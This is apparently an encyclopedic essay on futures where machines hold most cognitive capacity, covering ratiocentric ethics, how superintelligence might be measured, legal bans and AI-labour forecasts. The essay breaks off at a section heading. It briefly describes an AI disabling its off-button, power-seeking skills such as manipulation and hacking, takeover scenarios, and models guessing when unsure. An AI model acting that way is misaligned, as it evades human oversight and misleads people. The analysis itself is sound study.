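# Scenarios in which superintelligent machines hold most cognitive capacity, and their existential risks

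## Taking intelligence instead of humanity as the reference

Human beings have so far done most of the world's thinking, planning and inventing. For decades, computer scientists and philosophers have considered futures in which machines would do most of it. In some of these futures, humanity dies out, or survives but loses all say over its own affairs. In others, people live well alongside machines far more capable than themselves. In all of them, machines hold most of the world's *cognitive capacity*, which is the total ability of all minds and machines to do intellectual work.

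José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, came to such futures through the measurement of intelligence. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he proposed a common science of testing for people, animals and machines. Existing tests mostly use humans as the yardstick. In the book's *Preface* (2017), he described a wider perspective that covers any interactive system, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, and treats living things as particular cases.

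Most of the book is about tests and the theory behind them, but the seventeenth of its eighteen chapters, *Rooting for Ratiocentrism* (2017), is about society. In it, Hernández-Orallo took up a position he admitted was unconventional and perhaps politically incorrect, "using intelligence as a reference, instead of humanity". The title echoes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he was rooting for the machines. The chapter starts with personhood, moral agency (being answerable for what one does) and moral patiency (being owed consideration for one's own sake), then covers cognitive enhancement, risks from artificial agents, superintelligence and democracy. Hernández-Orallo asked whether intelligence should remain spread among many independent individuals and whether the right to vote should depend on how a being behaves, and he conceded that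 merely asking such questions is uncomfortable.

By his own description, he wrote this chapter from a more sceptical position than the rest of the book. He discussed several "ratiocentric scenarios" without predicting them, and could not show that they were likelier or better than other futures. He discussed them because, if they came true, measuring cognitive abilities would matter far more than it does now. In the closing chapter, *Exploitation and Exploration* (2017), he added that the project had grown mostly out of the new machines and hybrids that people already needed to measure, not out of speculation about "a world that does not yet exist and may never do".

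*The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Bayesian Investor's review of the book, found Hernández-Orallo consistent in asking for rigour, even where this restraint meant leaving the most important problems alone. His scepticism does not mean that he thinks the dangers are small. Hernández-Orallo, now also a research director at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, signed both *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter that called for a halt to the training of the largest models, and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

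### Reason, humanity and life

A *ratiocentric* view takes intelligence or reason as the reference for who counts and how to arrange society. An *anthropocentric* view takes human beings and their interests as the reference, and a *biocentric* view takes life. Jonathan Spelman's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) gives test cases on which these views disagree. If reasoning visitors arrived from another planet, a ratiocentrist would say that their interests matter because they act on reasons, while a strict anthropocentrist would have to say that they don't because the visitors are not human. A newborn child easily counts for an anthropocentrist but is a problem for a ratiocentrist, since newborns do not act on reasons. A ratiocentrist can reply that the child is *potentially* rational, but Spelman points out that it is unclear what potential rationality requires. If the last person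 on Earth wanted to cut down the last redwood for fun, only a biocentrist could object on the tree's behalf.

None of these cases involves a machine, but we could replace the visitors with a computer system that reasons and is not alive. The ratiocentrist would object to switching this system off for good. The anthropocentrist would not, and neither would the biocentrist, who would have spared the visitors and the redwood.

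People can accept several stances at once. Sebo (2022) mentions this option in *Moral Circle Explosion*, with separate duties to rational, sentient and living beings. The stances also have weaker forms. A moderate anthropocentrist may accept that other beings matter and hold only that humans matter more. This view avoids one of Spelman's objections to strict anthropocentrism, which is that if a small part of the population turned out to be rational aliens in disguise, nobody would conclude that they had never mattered.

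The idea that rational beings are the ones who count is much older than computers. Its best-known statement is in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant divided the world into things, which have value only as means to somebody's purposes, and persons, who are ends in themselves and may not be used merely as means. Persons have this status because they are rational. Kant wrote of "man and generally any rational being", so a person did not have to be human. Hernández-Orallo put his chapter in a part of the book called "The Kingdom of Ends", Kant's name for the community of rational beings.

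The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains, however, that Kant's "reason" is the capacity to lay down moral principles and to follow them, and that the status that comes with this capacity has no degrees. Someone who has it to a modest extent is the equal of someone who has it to perfection. Intelligence tests do not measure this capacity. A theorem-proving program might outdo every living mathematician and still be a thing in Kant's sense, because it lacked the capacity. A machine that did have it, and thought a thousand times better than any person, would have the same standing as a person. The conclusion that cleverer beings should come first requires a further premise, that standing grows with intelligence, which Kant does not support.

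A well-known difficulty with Kant's version is that it appears to exclude some people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, who seem to lack the capacity in question. Some Kantians accept this and say that we still have duties *regarding* such people, for instance out of kindness to their families. Others presume that every human being qualifies unless there is very strong evidence to the contrary. This presumption is humane, but it rests partly on the fact that the being is human, which ratiocentrists are not supposed to rely on.

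### What may happen and what ought to count

The word "ratiocentric" makes it easy to confuse the descriptive claim that machines may come to hold most of the world's cognitive capacity with the evaluative claim that intelligence, not humanity, *should* be the reference. The first claim does not establish the second. Engines have long supplied most of the world's mechanical power, and nobody thinks society should therefore take mechanical power as its reference. Treating intelligence differently requires an argument about value.

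In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) lay out an argument of this sort with two premises. The ethical premise is that beings with at least human-level capacities for conscious practical deliberation deserve at least equal rights with humans. The scientific premise is that AI systems will have such capacities in the near future. They consider neither premise unreasonable, and together the two could push humanity far down the order of moral priorities, especially if the systems are numerous and want things that conflict with what people want. But they allow that a reader who finds this conclusion absurd can take that as a reason to reject a premise.

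Much depends here on the word "conscious". Machines could hold nearly all of the world's cognitive capacity without being conscious of anything, in which case the scientific premise would be false even though the descriptive claim was true.

A companion argument by the same two philosophers shows that giving up humanity as the reference does not automatically make intelligence the reference. Suppose that what matters is the capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of the human capacity. The world's insects, which number about 10<sup>19</sup>, would then count as much as 10<sup>13</sup> people, more than a thousand times the number now alive. Insect welfare might therefore be the top priority of ethics, and a future built around it would not be ratiocentric.

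Many people accept the descriptive claim, or at least take it seriously, while rejecting the evaluative one. Much of the worry about AI takes this form, since the loss of human control is a catastrophe only if human interests still count when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. The technology entrepreneur Emad Mostaque gives an especially uncompromising version in a self-published paper, *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes personhood as "a standing, not a score". In Mostaque's view, personhood depends on what kind of beginning a being had and whether it belongs to a line that a community keeps as its own. No improvement in machines could undermine this position, but it also implies that the rational visitors from another planet are not persons unless some community adopts them.

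The opposite combination, taking intelligence as the reference but denying that machines will hold most of it, is just as coherent. Kant held that reason is what matters, and he was not thinking of machines. A present-day Kantian might agree and add that computers only imitate reasoning, or that they will never do more than a small share of it.

History also gives us reason to be wary of the evaluative claim. The philosopher Cave argues in *Intelligence* that calling somebody intelligent or unintelligent has always meant judging what that person is allowed to do as well as what they can do, and that those in power have used such judgements to excuse domination. This does not refute ratiocentrism, since people can misuse a true principle, but it is a reason to ask who would measure intelligence and what they would gain from the result.

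If a society adopted intelligence as its reference and machines had most of it, the machines would not necessarily override people. In Kant's version, humans remain persons, and the rule against using persons merely as means binds the stronger party as much as the weaker. A society might also try to keep intelligence spread over many independent individuals, as one of the questions in Hernández-Orallo's chapter suggests. *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, a blog post from the same year (Hernandez-Orallo, 2017), locates the main danger in the variance of intelligence, meaning how unequally it is distributed, more than in its quantity.

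Superior intelligence might not bring domination. Shortly after the book came out, Hernández-Orallo told the journalist Graham Templeton that, in his opinion, a system ten times more intelligent than others would not dominate them for that reason alone. Templeton's *Give a Robot Mouse an IQ Test* reports the remark with the caveat that nobody has a unit for "ten times more intelligent". If the lack of a measure undermines confident claims that machines will take over, it also undermines confident claims that they won't. Machines could also override people without any ratiocentric ideas, by pursuing some other goal that people stood in the way of.

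Hernández-Orallo has since treated the evaluative question as more central to the danger. In *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (2025), an interview with Steffen, he attributed the existential risk more to human disagreement than to systems getting out of control. The disagreement is over whether people will remain as they are, create other kinds of being, and grant those beings rights. He said that building something much more powerful than humans is a decision people have to make, not a given. That description is fair if somebody is in a position to decide, but it fits less well if many competing companies and governments each take a small step that none of them would have chosen for everyone.

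### Scenarios and forecasts

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes instead of others, such as a person or a program that works out its own steps towards a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, though this is hard to measure. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects or serves want. Examples of misalignment in Hernández-Orallo's blog post include a domestic robot that treats everything in the house as a resource and cooks the family pet for dinner, and a system that breaks the red button so that nobody can stop it.

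A *scenario* is a coherent course of events worked out from premises, such as that one laboratory gets far ahead of the rest. A *forecast* gives the probability of an outcome, and often a date. A scenario is bad if its steps do not follow from one another or if it relies on something impossible. A forecaster can reason without error and still be wrong about how often such things happen.

In the same interview, Hernández-Orallo compared the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will destroy life on Earth because big ones have struck before, roughly once in a hundred million years. There is no such record for AI. He did not think the existential risks were highly probable, but he thought that nobody could gauge them accurately, and took this as a reason to put more effort into understanding them. Scenarios are useful when the odds are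 unknown, because one can still examine their premises and steps. They can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but cannot make it more probable.

The scenarios fall into four families, depending on who ends up in charge:

- One system pulls ahead of all the others and becomes dominant.
- Many machine agents, none of them dominant, take over so much of the economy and public life that human influence drains away.
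- A few people command most of the machines, and through them everybody else.
- Machines become humanity's guardians, or its successors.

These families of scenarios overlap, and a single history could pass through several of them. For example, a small group might command the leading system for some years and then lose control of it. Alignment also matters differently in each family. A dominant system is dangerous mainly if it is misaligned, but machines commanded by a few people may be perfectly aligned with them and therefore useful for ruling everyone else. If machines replace humanity as its successors, an anthropocentrist and a ratiocentrist could agree on every event and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because one takes humanity as the reference and the other takes intelligence.

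## What superintelligence means and whether it can be measured

Most of these scenarios involve machines that are more intelligent than people, but writers have meant several different things by that. The oldest definition still in use comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would greatly outdo "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work.

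Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person, and the machines it designed would be better still. But the argument uses only one of the activities that the definition covers. A machine that designed computers brilliantly but wrote bad poetry would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, yet it could still start this process of successive improvement.

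Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is a little weaker than Good's because it requires great superiority over humans in "virtually all" domains of interest rather than in every one. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. The definition leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious.

Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence might take. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. In his example, a copy of a human mind running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything today across many general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind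 and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought any of the three could in time build the other two.

Some of these forms are harder to recognise than others. An examiner needs only human tests and a clock to show that a system has human abilities at ten thousand times human speed. To recognise a collective superintelligence, someone has to decide what counts as one system, because large companies and scientific communities already outperform any individual. Quality superintelligence is the hardest to recognise, because human examiners would have to grade work that no human could have done. They can do this for some work, such as proofs, which are usually much easier to check than to find, but it is less clear how they would grade a fifty-year political strategy.

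### Legg and Hutter's formula

Good and Bostrom both used humans as the point of comparison. Two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. They went through a long list of psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

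The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
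- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the "reference machine".
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
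- Υ(π), the sum of all the weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a better agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Universal intelligence is the sum of this sort of success over every possible game, puzzle and task.

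The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that gives 58 as the next number fits the first four just as well. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to do well on average by making the simpler guess.

Nobody can compute an agent's score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might do the same job, and the only general way to do that is to run them. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no method can always tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this "halting problem" as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. Legg and Hutter say the main drawback of their definition is that people can only approximate K.

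Another problem is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. However, an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a shift of 20 bits changes the weight about a millionfold. That can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

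Simple environments also dominate the sum, so an agent could score well and still be useless at running a hospital. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) gave complex environments more weight, replaced K with a quantity a computer can calculate, and proposed a test that adjusts to the examinee's level and gives a better estimate the longer it runs.

Legg and Hutter showed that one can define intelligence exactly without mentioning humans, which is what a ratiocentrist would want. But nobody knows what a human would score on their formula, so it does not define where superintelligence begins.

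### The demand to measure first

Hernández-Orallo thinks that this gap is a serious objection to much of the debate about superintelligence. The argument in Hernández-Orallo's blog post of 2017 comes down to three premises:

1. We cannot say much about the perils of superintelligence until we can measure intelligence effectively.
2. Intelligence is a bundle of behavioural features, and different beings have these features in different proportions.
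3. "Human-level" names no single point. People differ from one another, and they differ more as technology strengthens some of their abilities and lets others waste away.

If all this is right, a prediction such as "the machine will pass human level in 2030" has no definite meaning yet, and neither does a warning about what will happen afterwards.

He had learned how hard measurement is from a test of his own. In the late 1990s, he devised the *C-test*, in which the examinee continues a series of letters. One item is *a, d, g, j, …*, and the answer is *m*, because each letter comes three places after the one before. The questions look like those in an IQ test, but their difficulty has a different basis. In an IQ test, an item is hard if many people get it wrong. In the C-test, the difficulty of a series depends on the length and running time of the shortest program that generates it. The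 item above has a difficulty of 9. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …* has a difficulty of 12, because it interleaves two patterns, one moving forwards by two letters and the other backwards by one. (The next letter is *g*.)

Hernández-Orallo chose series that had no other pattern of similar simplicity, so the right answer did not depend much on the examiner's taste. The alphabet and its order were the only part of the test that looked to Bayesian Investor like an arbitrary cultural bias. People's results on the test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, although Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, admit that the experiment was an amateur one.

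A student project then undermined the plan to measure machine intelligence with intelligence tests. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a program of about 960 lines that had taken a quarter of a semester's work. It looked for arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci numbers and a few mixtures of these, and used a list of 25,143 words for questions about prefixes and suffixes. For every other type of question, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the score of a random guess. It still scored above 100, the human average, on some IQ tests, and did slightly better than people on the C-test.

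Nobody thought that the program was intelligent. In people, skill at continuing series correlates with many other abilities, so a short test can replace a long one. The program had this skill and almost no others. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo considered fixing this by keeping only the tests that machines fail. They compared the result to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Reading distorted letters separates people from machines for a few years, but it has little to do with intelligence.

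They also saw that the usual statistical fix would not work for machines. Psychologists identify which tests reflect general ability from how scores correlate across a population. Machines have no natural population, and the machines that exist change from year to year. One can even write a program that fails all the easy items and gets the hard ones right.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend the second and third of these premises more generally. They reject the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with narrow programs at the bottom, humans part of the way up and superintelligence at the top. Suppose someone lists every kind of mental task, weights each one and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else, using an equally plausible list and weights, could get a very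 different number, and there would be no fact about which of them was right.

Humans are an odd standard for general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling. People do well only in a narrow range of surroundings, and they are forgetful and slow at arithmetic compared with computers.

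Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls an AI a *savant system* if it surpasses humans at some tasks and falls well below them at others. Schneider puts today's chatbots in this category. She warns that people who are waiting for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is next may never see one, because a system could become extremely powerful without passing through a humanlike stage.

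Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term *strange intelligence* for such unfamiliar mixtures of strength and weakness, and they expect the mixtures to last as long as machines work differently from brains. Researchers can make an image classifier misidentify a photograph by altering it too slightly for any human to notice. They argue that this does not prove the classifier understands nothing, as critics claim, because humans fall for optical illusions and we do not conclude that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on an IQ test does not establish that a machine has broad abilities.

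Their criticism does more damage to the ladder than to Bostrom's definition. If one system beats another at every task on the list, it ranks higher whatever weights we choose, so "better than humans in all domains" makes sense even if intelligence is not a single quantity. But the word "virtually" in his definition allows exceptions, so we have to decide how to count domains and which exceptions are minor, which again requires arbitrary weights.

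The AI of late 2026 is a good test case. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

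Yet some leading models often guess when they do not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

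Whether this counts against "virtually all domains" depends on how one divides up the domains. If knowing the limits of one's knowledge is one domain among hundreds, a system can be poor at it and still qualify. If it is part of every domain, the failure is much more serious, because a doctor who makes up an answer half the time she is stumped is a bad doctor, however much she knows. These rates compare models only with one another, not with people, who also guess. The rates range from 4% to 59%, so frequent guessing by AI seems avoidable. This gap could close soon, but the definition doesn't specify how many others must also close before a system qualifies.

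### Measuring the abilities separately

If intelligence is a bundle, one can try to measure its parts rather than the total. Hernández-Orallo has done this with a large team. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), set out the method, and the team's paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

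The team wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person, both of which make a question harder without requiring any further ability. Every question gets a level on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample.

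The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that are no more demanding in any other respect. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

An ability score of this kind is more stable than a percentage of correct answers. Llama answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate correctly. Adding many more questions from the hardest level would have lowered that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed at 4.3. The score also does not depend on which other models take the test, so the lack of a natural population of machines no longer matters. The scales also help explain some old disagreements. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by researchers on the project, the same model can score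 above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the two tests make very different demands.

The scales can also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demand levels are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question's demand level is 4. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the demand levels. Its score was the probability that it would give a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the language models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks held back from training and 0.75 when whole tests were held back.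 A language model trained on the text of the questions, which needed much more computation, did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on held-back tasks.

Microsoft gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is the result for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, using the measure that runs from coin toss to perfect. The result on new tasks was 0.85, which is still good, but scores on this measure are not accuracy percentages.

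The method largely answers the measurement objection for the systems it covers. It treats intelligence as a bundle of abilities and does not need "human-level" to mean a single point. One of its scales covers the ability to tell what one knows from what one does not, where the guessing models do badly. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used results for 21 models and found that ability had risen on every scale, with at least one model above level 5 on each. But no question in the set is rated above 5. For most fields of knowledge, level 5 means graduate education or beyond, and for length it means at least 16 hours of work, so the method stops at about the point where superintelligence would begin. The questions also involve only text, and the 21 models did not include any of Anthropic's.

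The same analysis used 183 questions from an international school test to compare the models with pupils aged 13 and 14, a much lower standard than "any man however clever". The models overtook the pupils in 2023 and 2024.

Other researchers have returned to mathematics to measure the upper part of the scale. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes testing claims of superintelligence by measuring how well a system compresses and predicts data, without using human questions or answers. The examiner can make such problems as hard as they like. Given the example of the 960-line program, however, one would want to know what else a high-scoring system could do before calling it superintelligent.

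### Definitions in law

Legislators have to set a definite threshold, because people need to know what a law forbids. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill.

The list makes the ban easier to enforce, because particular traits are easier to check and appear earlier than superintelligence. If the bill covered only superintelligence, prosecutors would have to prove that a system was superior in nearly every human domain. The defence could point to any remaining gap, and the proof might come too late to be of use. But the list also makes the ban much wider, so the bill avoids the problem of defining superintelligence mostly by banning other things. The magazine Reason complained, in *Bernie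 Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), that the ban would cover systems already in use. Supporters may accept this, since they want to stop well short of the danger.

Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban covers an activity, so nobody would have to measure a level of intelligence to apply it. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and a court would have to decide how much of this help turns ordinary development into self-improvement.

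Another option is to regulate by a number that regulators can easily check. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But the number of operations is a poor guide to ability once training methods improve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

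Lawmakers can legislate despite these difficulties. Courts routinely apply vague words such as "reckless", and regulators can take advice on what the words mean in a given case. Hernández-Orallo himself now sits on the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office. A legal definition does not need to settle what intelligence is, provided that it picks out the systems lawmakers have reason to worry about.

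### Danger without a definition

The same point weakens the first premise of Hernández-Orallo's argument, that we cannot say much about the perils until we can measure intelligence. In the fourteenth century, Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) isolated travellers from plague areas, some five hundred years before anyone identified the bacterium. Its rulers were right to think the danger existed, although they could not measure it and would have managed it better if they could.

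Even with a perfect measure of intelligence, we would not know how dangerous a machine was. Bayesian Investor remarks that steady gains in IQ do not translate in any simple way into gains in "ability at world domination". We would also need to know what a system with a given score could do to people who oppose it.

A machine may need only a few abilities to be dangerous. Bostrom's book lists six that would matter most to a machine seeking power: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. A system that far surpassed every human organisation at these could be a threat even if it lacked many ordinary human skills, though it might not meet his definition of superintelligence. Good's argument likewise did not need a machine that was better at everything. A vague or unmeasurable definition of superintelligence is therefore no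 evidence that the risk is small.

This reply makes the measurement problem smaller, but does not remove it. Researchers still have to judge how good a system is at hacking or persuasion, and how good it would have to be. These questions are easier, because they can test the system against skilled people. It is much harder to say which combination of abilities would suffice. A plan to take control of anything large has many steps, and a system that often guesses when it lacks a fact could fail at any of them. Its human opponents might also find and exploit its blind spots, as researchers do with altered photographs. But they would have to find them in time, and several systems working together could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

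Hernández-Orallo considers machines with too little intelligence for the freedom they have a more urgent concern. Following the law, foreseeing consequences and learning what other people value all take intelligence, so he suggested that we should fear "supersilly" robots before supersmart ones. A system can be silly in this way and formidable in another, and an average of its abilities would obscure both the weakness and the strength. People could also gradually lose influence to machines that don't surpass them but are good enough and cheaper.

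## When machines hold most of the cognitive capacity

Machines of only adequate ability could do most of the world's thinking if there were enough of them. Whether they would then hold most of the cognitive capacity depends on how we measure it. We could convert all the intellectual work machines do into hours of ordinary human work and compare the total with what people do. We could instead say that machines hold most of the capacity once the best of them outperform the best people. Or we could ask who makes most of the consequential decisions, such as which drug goes to trial or whether a country goes to war.

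These measures can give different results. Imagine twenty billion office machines, each about as able as an average clerk, that process claims, answer letters and draft reports around the clock. If the best scientists are still people, and so are the judges, ministers and company directors, then machines do most of the work, but people have the highest ability and make the decisions. Imagine instead a single machine that surpasses every human expert but costs so much to run that its owners can afford only one question a month. It has the highest ability but does almost no work. A crude early-warning program with the authority to launch missiles does little work and has little ability, but it makes one of the most important decisions.

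Measuring cognitive capacity by total work makes sense only for tasks that can be divided. Ten thousand translators can translate ten thousand letters in the time one translator takes to translate one, but ten thousand people who know a little algebra will not prove a hard theorem together. Ability has to be compared field by field, because a system that excels at mathematics may be weak in other fields.

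It is hard to tell whether a person or a machine is making a decision. If a loan officer approves 99 of every 100 recommendations a program makes, she may agree with them or she may not be reading them. One test is whether she would also have approved the opposite recommendations. If so, the program is making the decisions.

### When would machines do half the work?

Work is the easiest of the three to count. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose ten million AI *instances*, meaning copies of a program running at the same time, each work at ten times human speed. Together they equal 100 million workers. The human workforce is about 3.6 billion, or 36 times as many. If the machine total doubles every six months and the human total stays the same, machines catch up after

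log<sub>2</sub>(3.6 billion ÷ 100 million) ≈ 5.2 doublings, or about 31 months.

The timing of parity depends more on the doubling time than on the starting figure. If 100 million is ten times too high, parity comes only 20 months later, whereas doubling once a year instead of twice would mean parity takes 62 months. The 3.6 billion figure is also a demanding threshold for cognitive parity, since many of those people do mostly physical work.

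We can check these inputs against published estimates. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its hardware. The company's models were producing about 19 trillion *tokens* a day (a token is a word or part of one). A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, then the company's leading model, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals that of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

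Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000. The illustrative figure of 100 million was therefore much too high for one company in 2025, though it falls inside Epoch AI's interval.

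That figure may be too low for the world at the end of 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory chips to estimate how much AI hardware manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. An agent can work nights and weekends, so it works the hours of about four full-time employees. The total is therefore equivalent to roughly 140 to 700 million workers. If it then doubled every six months, machines would match the hours of the human workforce 14 to 28 months later, in 2029 or 2030.

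The same hardware could instead run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. These agents would work as many hours as 8 billion workers, so machines would pass parity by the end of 2027 if all the chips were installed and did nothing else. This is a smaller version of the twenty billion clerks scenario, because Li and Bye count hours and not the quality of the work. They also warn that demand may not keep up with this supply. So far, supply seems to be lagging instead. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

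Li and Bye make no allowance for speed, and "ten times human speed" is ambiguous, because a machine can produce text ten times as fast as a person and still take longer to finish a task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a rough estimate on a personal blog, assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month. That is 100 tokens a second, about twelve times the pace of human thought on Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed from 17 minutes to nearly three hours for a task that takes a person one hour.

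The six-month doubling is close to what researchers have measured. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. That growth means doubling about every five and a half months. From the illustrative starting point, machines would reach parity in 36 months at Emberson's rate and 28 months at Li's.

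A much faster rate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treat cognitive parity between AI and humans as a stage on the way to a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In their own summary of the paper, published by Forethought under the same title, they say that the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold every year. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a forum post about the paper, calculates that the AI population could grow 25 times a year, because the hardware running models has grown 2.5 times a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen tenfold a year. At that rate, the 31 months shrink to about 13. But the tenfold fall in cost is for a fixed level of ability, so the calculation describes a fast-growing population of machines no cleverer than today's. Companies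 that want cleverer machines will spend some of the savings on them.

### Work that machines cannot do

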